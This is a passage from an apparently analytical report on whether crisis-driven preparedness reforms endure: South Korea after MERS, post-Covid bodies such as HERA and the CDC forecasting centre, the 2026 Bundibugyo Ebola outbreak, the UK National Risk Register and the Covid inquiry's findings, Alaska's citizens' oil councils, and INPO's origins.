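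Witek and Schwartz accept that decay over time explains little of the American failure. The Ebola outbreak was only six years earlier, the outgoing administration had treated pandemics as a priority, and officials had rehearsed one the year before. Witek and Schwartz instead blame political leaders for playing down the danger. This explanation fits the White House directorate and the unused playbook well, but the empty shelves less well.

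### What South Korea changed after MERS

South Korea also reformed after SARS, but the reforms failed their first serious test. In 2007 its disease agency opened a division for public health crises in response to a WHO call for national pandemic plans. MERS arrived eight years later and spread through 17 hospitals. A few patients who each infected many others accounted for 83 per cent of transmissions, and 44 per cent of the 186 people infected were patients who caught the virus in hospital. The country lost about $2.6 billion in tourism.

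Afterwards the government drew up a list of 48 tasks, and three groups of them mattered most in 2020.

South Korea's 2011 privacy act in principle prohibits officials from collecting personal data without consent. After MERS, parliament changed the law on contagious diseases to override parts of that act for people who have or may have an infection. In 2020 officials could therefore trace contacts through credit card payments, phone locations and security cameras without asking for new powers during the emergency.

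The government also designated 20 regional hospitals for infectious diseases and equipped them with negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from escaping. It also looked at customs that had spread MERS, such as relatives nursing patients on crowded wards.

Testing made the most visible difference. The disease agency had begun a project in 2017 to detect coronaviruses in general, and narrowed it to the new virus in early 2020. By 31 January, 18 sites could return a result within six hours. Officials urged private companies to produce tests, and within about a month the country could run 10,000 a day. Meanwhile, in the United States, the CDC's first test was faulty, which slowed screening. The idea for the drive-through test centres that other countries copied came from a 2018 discussion about handing out antidotes after a biological attack.

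### Whether recency explains the difference

The simplest explanation for South Korea's success is that MERS was recent. The country's MERS outbreak came five years before Covid-19, while Canada's SARS outbreak came 17 years before. With the four-year decay time used earlier, 29 per cent of a surge would remain after five years and about 1 per cent after 17. Canada's results are roughly what we would expect from atrophy, and Witek and Schwartz interpret them that way.

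The United States does not fit. Its Ebola scare came only a year before MERS, and the same formula would leave 22 per cent of the surge, not very different from South Korea's 29 per cent. Something else must explain the difference between the two countries, possibly the size of the shock. MERS killed 38 people in South Korea and emptied its hotels, while Ebola mainly frightened Americans.

The form of the reforms seems at least as important. South Korea put its lessons into a statute, hospital buildings and laboratory work, while the White House put many of its own into an office and a playbook that the next president could ignore. South Korea also had a change of party between the two outbreaks, when Moon Jae-in, who had led the opposition during MERS, became president in 2017, but the reforms continued. American experience suggests that a change of party can endanger such reforms, but Moon's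 party had attacked the previous government's handling of MERS and so had good reason to keep the improvements.

Other causes were unrelated to reform. South Koreans already wore masks against dust and air pollution. Before MERS, the country already had among the most hospital beds per person in the rich world. Witek and Schwartz also point to trust in authority. In a March 2020 survey, 78 per cent agreed that the government should relax human rights protections to contain the virus, a step many other electorates might not have accepted.

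Three countries are too few to separate at least four plausible causes. A five-year gap is also too short to prove that a reform is permanent, as the earlier calculation of staff numbers showed. Better evidence on durability comes from the failure of 2015, when an eight-year-old crisis division could not stop MERS from spreading between hospitals.

### What Covid-19 created

Covid-19 was a much larger shock than any of these, and governments responded with new institutions as well as money.

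The United States created two disease-warning units. One is the CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics. President Biden ordered the creation of a national center for epidemic forecasting on his first full day in office, in January 2021, and it started with $200 million of emergency money. It models how outbreaks might develop and works with states that want to use the models. It also publishes a forecast before each winter's respiratory illness season, and it issued one in August 2025 despite heavy staff cuts elsewhere in the CDC. This annual forecast gives it more obvious work in years without an epidemic than the other American bodies founded after one.

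The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy has done worse. Congress created it by law in December 2022, largely to prevent a repeat of 2018, when a president could dissolve the previous office on his own authority. It opened in 2023, but after President Trump returned in January 2025, his administration left it almost without staff. The law kept the office in existence but could not make the president hire people or listen to them. Israel's Commission for Future Generations ended in much the same way, when it still had a legal mandate but no commissioner.

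The European Commission set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) in September 2021. Its main job is to make sure that Europe can develop, buy and distribute vaccines, medicines and equipment in an emergency, and it also assesses threats. Its budget of about €6 billion covers an unusually long period, 2022 to 2027. Although it is called an authority, HERA is a department of the Commission, which can reorganise it without a vote in the European Parliament. Its initial funding has not yet run out, so the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, will be the first real test of whether HERA lasts.

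Germany and the WHO announced a hub for pandemic and epidemic intelligence in May 2021, and it opened in Berlin that September. It develops tools for finding outbreaks in public data, including a shared system that takes about a fifth of its input from Canada's GPHIN. The Canadian and international systems therefore partly depend on each other, and cuts to GPHIN also weaken the hub. Bloodworth and colleagues see value in overlapping networks because one may detect an outbreak that another misses. The WHO has since lost its largest national donor, the United States.

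The fifth product of the pandemic is a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's member states adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Ten days later the editorial *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* welcomed the consensus and asked whether this time would be different, given how hard it is to justify spending on threats that have not happened. The member states left the most disputed subject to an annex, which they hoped to settle by May 2026. The annex is meant to settle how countries that share samples of a dangerous virus will share in the resulting vaccines. Countries cannot sign the agreement without the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

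A large crisis has thus produced a legal commitment, two bodies with several years of funding, an office that exists only in name, and a forecasting centre that still produces forecasts. These bodies are three to five years old, about the age at which American agencies are most likely to be closed.

### The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026

The next serious test came before the Pandemic Agreement was in force. In May 2026 the WHO reported an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a province in the north-eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. By the middle of the month officials had counted 600 suspected cases and 139 deaths, making it the largest Bundibugyo outbreak on record, according to *The Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Emergency and the erosion of global health security* (Titanji, 2026). Two cases had appeared in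 Kampala, the capital of Uganda.

On 17 May, the WHO's director-general became the first to declare an international emergency without convening the expert committee that normally advises on it. The declaration was fast, but detection appears to have been slow, since hundreds of suspected cases so close to the declaration probably mean that the virus had been spreading for some time. Fighting in Ituri had driven large numbers of people from their homes, which would make any outbreak there hard to find.

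Titanji, a doctor and researcher in infectious diseases, blames a cycle of neglect followed by late reaction, and blames the United States in particular. The American government had dismantled USAID, which paid for much of the region's disease surveillance, and had left the WHO. Argentina completed its withdrawal from the WHO in March 2026. Titanji accepts that the WHO needed reform, that one country should not have funded so much of its budget, and that decades of aid had often made health systems dependent on donors. But Titanji objects to withdrawing support before anything has replaced it.

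It is uncertain how much the cuts slowed detection. The article is an opinion piece written in the first weeks of the outbreak, and it does not compare surveillance before and after the cuts. Congo ended another Ebola outbreak in December 2025, after most of the cuts. That outbreak was smaller, in a more peaceful province, and involved the Zaire species, for which there was a vaccine. Conflict and the lack of a vaccine may explain as much of the difference between the outbreaks as the loss of American money.

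The West African Ebola epidemic led to vaccines against the species that caused it, but not against the Bundibugyo species. Vaccine candidates for the Zaire species had stalled for years until that virus killed more than 11,300 people in West Africa. Researchers then moved them into human trials, and two are now licensed. Scientists discovered the Bundibugyo virus in 2007, and the US government holds a patent covering it, yet nobody developed a vaccine.

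Much else from that period has also lasted. African laboratories can now identify an outbreak and share the virus's genetic sequence within days, and health workers have quickly contained recent outbreaks of Marburg and Sudan virus, both relatives of Ebola. After twelve years, these are among the most durable results of any crisis covered so far, though later outbreaks have kept the skills in use. The gains were greatest against the species that caused the epidemic. Two earlier outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus gave governments the same kind of warning on a smaller scale, but led to no vaccine in nineteen years.

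## The United Kingdom's risk register and horizon scanning, 2004 to 2026

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, the British government's own assessments ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious emergency the country faced. Officials updated the assessments, published them in a register and ran pandemic exercises, yet the country was badly unprepared in 2020.

The evidence is unusually full because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry can compel people to hand over documents and testify on oath. Its first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), drew on 68 witnesses and more than 18,000 documents. Heather Hallett, a former judge who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that even those preparations were inadequate.

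### The crises behind the Civil Contingencies Act

In September 2000 hauliers and farmers protesting against fuel tax blockaded refineries, and many petrol stations ran dry within days. Severe floods followed that autumn. In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease spread among livestock, and the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals. Britain's emergency laws, from 1920 and 1948, were meant mainly for dealing with strikes and enemy attack. In July 2001 the government set up the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others for the prime minister. The attacks on the United States two months later added to the pressure for a new law.

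The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires emergency services, councils and health bodies to assess the risks in their area, plan for them and work together in local resilience forums. These duties fall mostly on local bodies, and the Act doesn't require a national register. The register has still been one of the most durable products of any crisis covered so far, even though it has no founding law and American agencies without one were more likely to close.

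### How officials write an entry

Officials first decide whether a risk is likely enough to include in the register. In 2014 and 2016 they left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 they lowered the threshold to 1 in 100,000 but shortened the period to one or two years.

The lead government department, the one closest to the subject, then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. For pandemics this is the Department of Health and Social Care. The pandemic scenario in the Cabinet Office's 2023 register assumes that 4 per cent of people with symptoms need hospital care, 2.5 per cent die, and the emergency lasts at least nine months. The 2026 scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. In a country of 67 million, that would mean about 33.5 million people ill and, at the 2023 rates, 1.3 million in hospital and 840,000 dead.

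In 2018 health officials told a new minister that the chance of an influenza pandemic was about 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to 14 per cent, which falls in the 5 to 25 per cent band that scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood. Three events are a small sample, but two or four pandemics would have given 10 or 18 per cent, which also score 4. The pandemic entry still scores 4 in 2026.

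Assessors consider seven kinds of harm when scoring impact, including deaths, economic damage and loss of essential services, and base the score mainly on the most severe consequences. A pandemic gets the maximum score of 5. The method for the 2019 assessment also included a step for rating confidence in the scores, according to extracts released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Panels of outside experts now challenge the results.

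The lead department is then responsible for a plan. The Cabinet Office also turns the scenarios into common planning assumptions, so that hospitals and councils can prepare for consequences that several dangers share. In 2026 officials checked 23 national capabilities against these assumptions, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the previous year's plan. Michael Power's warning applies at this last step, because a department can complete its scenario and scores without buying or rehearsing anything.

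### Ten editions in eighteen years

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. Until 2019 the government produced two such assessments, one covering domestic emergencies over five years and the other covering wider security risks over twenty.

| Period | Classified: domestic emergencies | Classified: security risks | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2009 | Every year | – | 2008 |
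| 2010 to 2014 | Every year | 2010, 2012 | 2010, 2012, 2013 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 2016 | 2015, 2017 | 2015, 2017 |
| 2019 to 2026 | Single assessment in 2019 and 2022, then rolling updates | | 2020, 2023, January 2025, July 2026 |

The register has continued under Labour, a coalition, the Conservatives and Labour again, and the longest gap between editions was a little over three years, so it easily passes the tests of existence and output. The classified work slowed, though. Officials produced ten domestic assessments in the ten years to 2014 but only one between then and the 2019 merger.

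The merger also shortened the official time horizon, from twenty years in the old security assessment to between two and five years in the present one. The government did not publish an analysis of risks that develop more slowly until 2025.

The contents have changed more than the format. In the foreword to the 2023 edition, the government promised to be more open about the country's risks, and the Cabinet Office described 89 of them under nine themes. The 2026 edition adds a failure of digital systems, drawing on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water supplies, after reported attacks on the water industry. It also takes account of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. After new analysis, the government raised its impact rating for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic. It treats artificial intelligence mainly as a long-term pressure that can worsen other risks.

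Crises have clearly changed the register in lasting ways, but the government often added a risk only after it had occurred. Volcanic ash from Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace in April 2010, and volcanic eruptions entered the public register in 2012. Such an entry is useful if the same thing happens again, but the government relied on horizon scanning for unprecedented dangers.

### Horizon scanning inside Whitehall

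The government had run a science-based Foresight programme since 1994, with long studies by outside experts. In 2005 it added a Horizon Scanning Centre, which did shorter projects and helped departments do their own. A 2006 Foresight study examined infectious diseases over the following ten to twenty-five years, including those that pass from animals to people.

In 2013 Jon Day, who chaired the committee that prepares joint intelligence assessments for ministers, published a review of horizon scanning across government. He found that departments were doing plenty of it, but nobody coordinated the work and it had too little influence on policy. To direct the work centrally, the Cabinet Office set up a small secretariat, and a group of the most senior civil servants, led by the cabinet secretary, was to choose subjects and discuss the results.

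The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on the new arrangements in May 2014. It feared that the programme had become an "echo chamber" for views already held in Whitehall. Few outsiders took part, and little of the work reached the public. The government also now had two central units with similar names, the Cabinet Office's secretariat and the older centre in the Government Office for Science. The committee wanted the science office, which had better links with researchers outside government, to lead.

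The government replied that summer and combined the two units into one team serving both the cabinet secretary and the chief scientific adviser. This dealt with the duplication but left senior officials in control of the work. The Government Office for Science still has a futures team, which published its manual for officials in 2024. A central team and a body of methods have therefore survived, but there is much less evidence that the scanning changed decisions, which was the weakness Day had found.

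The inquiry found that scientific advisers worked in a similarly closed way. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the government's advisory group for new respiratory viruses, told Hallett that officials filled the agenda with set tasks and left no time to consider the unexpected. The chair of the vaccination committee could not recall the health department asking it to plan for any pandemic other than influenza. Jonathan Van-Tam, who had chaired the respiratory group, thought advisory committees should answer only the questions put to them. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested that advisers spend 80 per cent of their time on the government's questions and 20 per cent on their own, and Hallett agreed with him.

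Van-Tam's approach keeps advice relevant, but it depends on ministers and officials knowing what to ask. Oliver Letwin, the minister who oversaw much of this work until 2016, said he could not have overruled the experts, but he later thought he should have wondered whether they had "asked the right questions".

### The only pandemic on the list

Before Covid-19, the classified assessments contained two infectious disease scenarios, one for pandemic influenza and one for a limited outbreak of any other new disease.

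| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

By June 2023, the United Kingdom had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. That is over 1,100 times the number in the 2019 scenario for a new disease and a little over a quarter of the number in the influenza scenario.

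The low figures, 200 deaths among 2,000 patients, were based on the SARS epidemic, which also killed about one in ten patients. An expert committee had advised in 2013 that an outbreak of this kind was "likely", but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse. The department adopted the likely outbreak as its worst case and left out the committee's uncertainty.

The scenario for a new disease assumed that contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control, while the one for influenza left out the effect of countermeasures because officials could not predict how well they would work. A reader comparing the 200 deaths in the first scenario with the 820,000 in the second would have thought that influenza was thousands of times more dangerous, but part of the difference came from these assumptions.

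Hallett names four other flaws in the assessments besides this reliance on one scenario:

- Planners prepared for the effects of a disease more than for stopping its spread.
- They took too little account of how one emergency leads to another, or of the harm that the response itself can do.
- They overlooked people made vulnerable by poverty and poor health.
- They did not connect the assessment to what the country could actually do, such as how many people it could test.

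The first and last of these flaws had practical consequences. The only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and assumed that a new virus almost certainly could not be contained. It aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in fifteen weeks. Officials who called the country well prepared meant that it could manage deaths on this scale.

Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, called this a "flawed doctrine" and a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus, though he had been in charge of the strategy for eighteen months before the pandemic. Whitty partly agreed, but he also saw the need for a plan for when everything else has failed. The two mistakes are probably connected. Influenza often passes from one person to the next within two or three days, which leaves little time to trace contacts. Planning for a slower virus such as SARS would have given officials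 more reason to think tracing could work.

Several people inside government had pointed out these weaknesses. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, a review by Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, warned that readers might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. Mark Walport, the chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling disasters but unevenly for preventing them. He raised this twice more in 2014 and later told Hallett he had begun to sound "like a broken record". In July 2019, six months before the virus arrived, his successor, Patrick Vallance, complained that the method did not capture links between risks, and the official in charge agreed to explore the problem.

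Other parts of government made little use of the register's top entry, a pandemic. The Treasury planned for financial crises but had no economic plan for a pandemic. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that no Western finance ministry, as far as he knew, had planned for telling a whole population to stay at home for months. He is probably right, which suggests that the failure was not unique to Britain. But the Treasury could have studied the cost of milder measures, such as closing schools, without foreseeing a lockdown.

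Wales had no risk register of its own. Scotland produced one in 2018, mainly by replacing the British population figures with Scottish ones. Influenza therefore dominated planning in all four nations, and a separate assessment in one of them was unlikely to reveal this mistake.

### A SARS plan that nobody could produce

Between 2008 and 2019, the national risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS and that this plan would be the basis for dealing with any future outbreak. Hallett asked the government for the plan but received none for SARS, MERS or any other dangerous infection that needs specialist care. She was "not satisfied that such plans ever existed".

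The inquiry did obtain two narrower plans, both interim. The Health Protection Agency, then the national public health body, produced one for SARS in December 2003. Its successor, Public Health England, produced one for MERS in 2014, marked as internal. Neither set out what the whole government would do or how it would organise mass quarantine or border controls.

The 2003 document refers to companion plans by the health departments and the NHS, so a national plan may have existed and the department may have lost it. If there was no plan, the case differs from Lee Clarke's fantasy documents, which are written plans. Either way, the difference matters little for 2020, because officials copied a reassuring sentence from one edition to the next for more than a decade, and apparently nobody opened the plan to check whether it was still any good.

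### Exercises and their unfinished lessons

British officials often rehearsed epidemics, and the exercises identified most of what would go wrong in 2020. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 during the SARS epidemic, drew attention to contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. An exercise in Northern Ireland that December pointed to a need for more thought about preventing the initial spread. After Ebola, the NHS set up four specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, but they had eight beds in total.

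In February 2016 Exercise Alice tested how England would handle an imaginary MERS outbreak that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of some 17,000 people the year before and agreed twelve actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing on the Korean outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and the Korean briefing and the quarantine comparison were never completed. South Korea's reforms after its 2015 outbreak proved very useful in 2020.

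Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. The report listed 22 lessons, including the danger of moving hospital patients into a care system without the capacity for them.

Ministers responded to Cygnus by setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in March 2017 to carry out a programme of work by early 2018. But the ministerial committee that had asked for it never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from the exercise was still incomplete. One useful product was a draft emergency bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020.

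Few people outside central government could press for the rest. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, did not learn that Alice had taken place until the autumn of 2022, through the inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed local planning.

Research had a similar gap. Scientists can prepare a study in advance so that it can start when a new disease appears. From 2009 to January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such studies, an average of roughly £380,000 a year for the risk it ranked highest.

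### The officials' defence

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, argued that no government can plan for everything. Her staff used a limited set of scenarios to work out what capabilities the country needed, and people could adapt those capabilities to whatever happened. Writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than she had. Letwin added that no amount of horizon scanning will remove surprises. Some departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

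The black swan argument is weak because SARS and MERS had both appeared in the previous twenty years, and an expert witness called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Hammond's argument about limits is much stronger. The inquiry's own experts said it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. Experts across the Western world also regarded influenza as the greatest danger, and influenza remains the largest predictable one.

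Still, officials could have planned for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza without foreseeing this particular virus. That one extra scenario would have made them consider how to test and trace at scale. They might then have bought nothing, just as they failed to act on many lessons from the exercises. Hallett's view that Britain would have been far better prepared is plausible, but the inquiry judged the warnings knowing they had proved correct.

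In 2018 and 2019 the government moved staff from pandemic work to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which left the pandemic programme short of people. But the programme had already missed its early 2018 deadline. Ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal planning also helped in 2020, because it left the government with about 15,000 additional staff, larger stocks of medicines and a better knowledge of supply chains.

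Since 2009 the Cabinet Office had dealt with at least 32 emergencies that drew people away from other work, or more than two a year. A small office handled both response and preparation, so each crisis took staff from planning for the next one. This is the reverse of atrophy of vigilance, because the office had too few quiet years. A longer gap between crises might have helped.

### Repairs since 2020

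The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first outside review of the classified assessment in 2021, sixteen years after the first edition. It recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and relying less on likelihood, which is often hard to estimate. In 2022 the health department rewrote the pandemic entry. A page of that year's assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), describes a pandemic with an "unassumed transmission route" instead of an influenza pandemic.

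The rewritten scenario keeps much of what the old one assumed. The 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would have symptoms, and that up to 4 per cent of those people would need hospital care and 2.5 per cent would die. The recent registers use the same three figures, and the 2022 and 2023 versions still leave out the effect of any response. A disease that killed one patient in ten, as SARS did, and infected half the population would kill more than three million people. Planners may reasonably judge that too unlikely, but using a single scenario leaves no place in the register to assess it.

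The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) covers health dangers over the next five years. The agency, which took over much of Public Health England's work, grouped them under seven themes, including respiratory, contact, blood-borne and insect-borne infection, and wrote a worst case for each hazard. This gives planners several kinds of epidemic to consider, though still only one severity for each.

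In July 2025 the UK Government (2025) published an update on the inquiry's recommendations. The table compares that update with the Cabinet Office's progress report of July 2026. In both documents the government is reporting on its own work.

| Subject | Done by July 2026 | Promised or declined |
|---|---|---|
| Several scenarios for each risk | Review of the method under way | Changes from 2027 |
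| Slow-moving dangers | First public Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | – |
| Links between risks | Digital tool built and tested | First users across government from July 2026 |
| National pandemic exercise | Held in autumn 2025 | Public report due in winter 2026 |
| Pandemic strategy | Published in March 2026 | Improvements to capabilities by 2030 |
| Cabinet Office to replace lead departments in the largest emergencies | Cabinet Office shares the lead | Abolition of lead departments declined |
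| One emergency strategy for the whole country | Resilience Action Plan, July 2025 | Single strategy declined |
| Outside challenge | Red team examined national capabilities; trial of independent panels, December 2025 | Full programme of panels |

The Chronic Risks Analysis describes 26 risks that build up gradually, under themes such as technology, the environment and the economy. It restores some of the long-term perspective that the country lost when officials merged the two classified assessments. When departments update the register, they must now explain how these gradual risks affect the sudden ones. This requirement is more promising than the document itself because it gives departments a reason to read the analysis.

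The government has promised the most important change but has not yet made it. The inquiry wanted it to stop relying on single worst cases, but the 2026 register still has one for each risk. If the changes begin on time, they will come six years after the academy recommended them. The Cabinet Office reports that its approach to pandemics now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread. But the department began its detailed response planning with respiratory diseases and intended to adapt that plan to the other routes afterwards.

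The government has a reasonable case for lead departments. It argues that energy officials, for example, should lead on restoring electricity because they know the power companies, while the Cabinet Office coordinates everyone else. But when two bodies are in charge, each can leave a task to the other. A document setting out what the government expects of lead departments was meant to prevent this. It was due by the end of 2025, but by July 2026 the government had postponed it to that autumn. The pandemic strategy, originally due in autumn 2025, came out about six months late.

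Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise the country had held, took place on schedule, with three main days between September and November 2025. Its early findings informed the new strategy. Hallett had asked for a public report within three months of any exercise and a plan of action within six, but the government allows itself up to a year for the report. Publication matters more in this case than in most, because the lessons of Exercises Alice and Cygnus were not fully acted on while very few outsiders knew about them.

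In 2022 the government also split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the office responsible for the risk register, into a crisis response unit and a long-term preparation unit, which might have kept planners from being diverted to the next emergency. In 2025 it recombined them in a single directorate. A joint office can apply lessons from emergencies quickly, but managers can also move its planners to crisis work more easily, as happened before 2020.

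Funding is the least visible part of the reforms. A senior official told the inquiry in 2023 that the previous government's resilience plan came with no new funding and that funding might fall. The 2026 progress report lists modest sums, such as £3.5 million for the year to strengthen local forums in five areas.

With wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, the government is updating its plans for an attack on the British mainland and has promised a national home defence exercise in 2027. This work could crowd out other preparations, as counter-terrorism did in the United States after 2001, although the Cabinet Office plans for all hazards together and some of the war planning would also help in a pandemic. Cabinet Office staff must prepare for the exercise while also completing the review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the public report on Pegasus and the new method for assessing risks, all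 due between winter 2026 and the end of 2027.

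## Watchdogs set up after industrial accidents

Some of the longest-lasting safety bodies each monitor a single hazardous industry, where companies or workers lose something if the monitoring stops. By contrast, few people outside government lose anything immediately if officials neglect an entry in Britain's risk register. Three American examples of these bodies are the citizens' councils that monitor oil shipping in Alaska, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. They resemble early-warning offices more than foresight units, because they look for faults in existing operations.

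### The citizens' councils in Alaska

After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, many people blamed complacency among the oil companies and the officials who supervised them. Congress recorded this view in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 and proposed involving local citizens in oversight, as was already done at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland. A group of Alaskan residents had signed a contract in February 1990, before the Act passed that August, with Alyeska, the pipeline consortium that also runs the Valdez oil terminal, according to *About the Council* by the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council. The Act provided for this council and a second one for Cook Inlet, further west.

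Under the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title, the councils may only advise, and they can sue only over a contract. But the law protects their existence unusually well. The Prince William Sound council's term lasts as long as the pipeline operates. The industry must pay for the councils, and government approval of the companies' oil spill plans is valid only while it does. Alyeska can meet these obligations through its own contract with the council, as long as the Coast Guard certifies every year that the council represents local communities and serves the aims of the Act. If the contract or the certification lapsed, the stricter default rules would apply.

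The Act set the industry's payment for Prince William Sound at up to $2 million a year, rising with inflation. Alyeska paid about $4.27 million in the 2025 financial year, according to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025). That is roughly $1.8 million in 1990 prices. Congress was still strengthening the legal protection in 2014, 25 years after the spill, when it replaced Cook Inlet's ceiling of $1 million with a minimum of $1.4 million.

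The council's 19 member organisations include towns, fishing groups and Alaska Native corporations. Every morning its staff read two Alyeska reports, one on the tanker schedule and one on available response vessels. They meet Alyeska's managers monthly, observe spill drills, and record vessel delays, incidents and near misses. Since 1993 the council has also tested mussels and sediment for oil. It also has an annual certification deadline.

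The council's advice sometimes produces results, though slowly. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the liners meant to keep oil out of groundwater if a storage tank leaks. In 2019 the council urged the state to make sure the liners worked, and the state has given Alyeska until November 2028 to finish inspecting them. The council also campaigned for repairs to a weather buoy that the Coast Guard uses to decide whether loaded tankers may leave. The buoy failed in December 2023 and worked only briefly between then and its repair in June 2025. Alaska's members of Congress also pressed for the repair, so the council was not solely responsible for it.

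The council's access also has limits. A fire broke out near a crude oil tank at the terminal in August 2023, and more than two years later the council still had not received the investigation report it had requested. The council's account of its work comes from its application to keep its certification, but it reports such failures openly there.

The Coast Guard has certified the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council until 28 February 2027 (PWSRCAC, *Council recertified by U.S. Coast Guard*). It renewed the Cook Inlet council's certification for the year to August 2026 (*Recertification of Cook Inlet Regional Citizens' Advisory Council*, 2025). Congress had hoped to set up similar programmes at other major American oil terminals, but the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 still provides only for the two in Alaska.

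### What Busenberg's study can show

Busenberg compared Alaska's oil trade before and after the 1989 spill. The precautions introduced when the pipeline opened in 1977 had weakened by then. After the spill, governments and companies introduced stronger ones, such as tugs to escort loaded tankers, and these were still in place two decades later. Witek and Schwartz report that Busenberg bases his case for sentinel organisations on this record.

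The comparison holds the place, the industry and the company constant, which makes it better than a simple count of surviving bodies. But the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also required double-hulled tankers and made companies liable for more of the damage from a spill, which gave them their own reasons to stay careful. The pipeline carried 744 million barrels in 1988 and only 170 million in 2024, which means far fewer tanker voyages that could go wrong. One region is not enough to show how much each change contributed.

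Evidence from a second region would help. The National Science Foundation (1997) funded a three-year comparison of Valdez with Sullom Voe to find out whether community involvement counteracts atrophy of vigilance, but the grant record gives only the hypothesis and no results.

The spill produced another watchdog in Alaska, the Joint Pipeline Office, which dates from 1990 and coordinates 12 federal and state agencies that oversee the pipeline and the terminal. *Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, traces its decline. Until 2004 the agencies shared an office in Anchorage and published joint reports. The last monitoring report came out in 2007 and the last newsletter in 2009. In 2018 the lead federal agency cut its staff in Valdez from three to one and moved the remaining employee from technical oversight to permits. The Joint Pipeline Office now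 mainly holds monthly meetings.

Some of this decline was reasonable, because Alyeska had fewer construction projects that needed review and a federal pipeline safety agency had taken on more of the inspections. But after the 2023 fire, a letter from the Joint Pipeline Office listed five agencies' responsibilities and showed that none had specific authority over the tank-cleaning process involved.

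The council has its own statute and only one job, whereas the Joint Pipeline Office rested on an agreement between agencies that all had other work. Alyeska's money does not explain why the council did better, because the company also reimbursed the office's two lead agencies for their oversight costs. The council helped expose the office's decline. It had complained about weakening oversight for over 15 years, and after it published a critical study of safety at the terminal in 2023, Alaska's two senators asked for the audit.

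### The nuclear industry's institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, and nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

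The industry began planning INPO within months of the accident. Mattson (1979), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, recorded a meeting about it in August. In October the president's commission on the accident recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to a 1991 GAO audit. By July 1980 INPO (1980) was reporting trial evaluations at three utilities.

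No statute or presidential order created the institute, and the companies that own the plants pay for it. In a blog post on why INPO works, Devanney attributes their motive to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every reactor owner to contribute to the damages if another owner's plant has a very costly accident, so one careless owner is a financial danger to all the others. Membership is legally voluntary, but he adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

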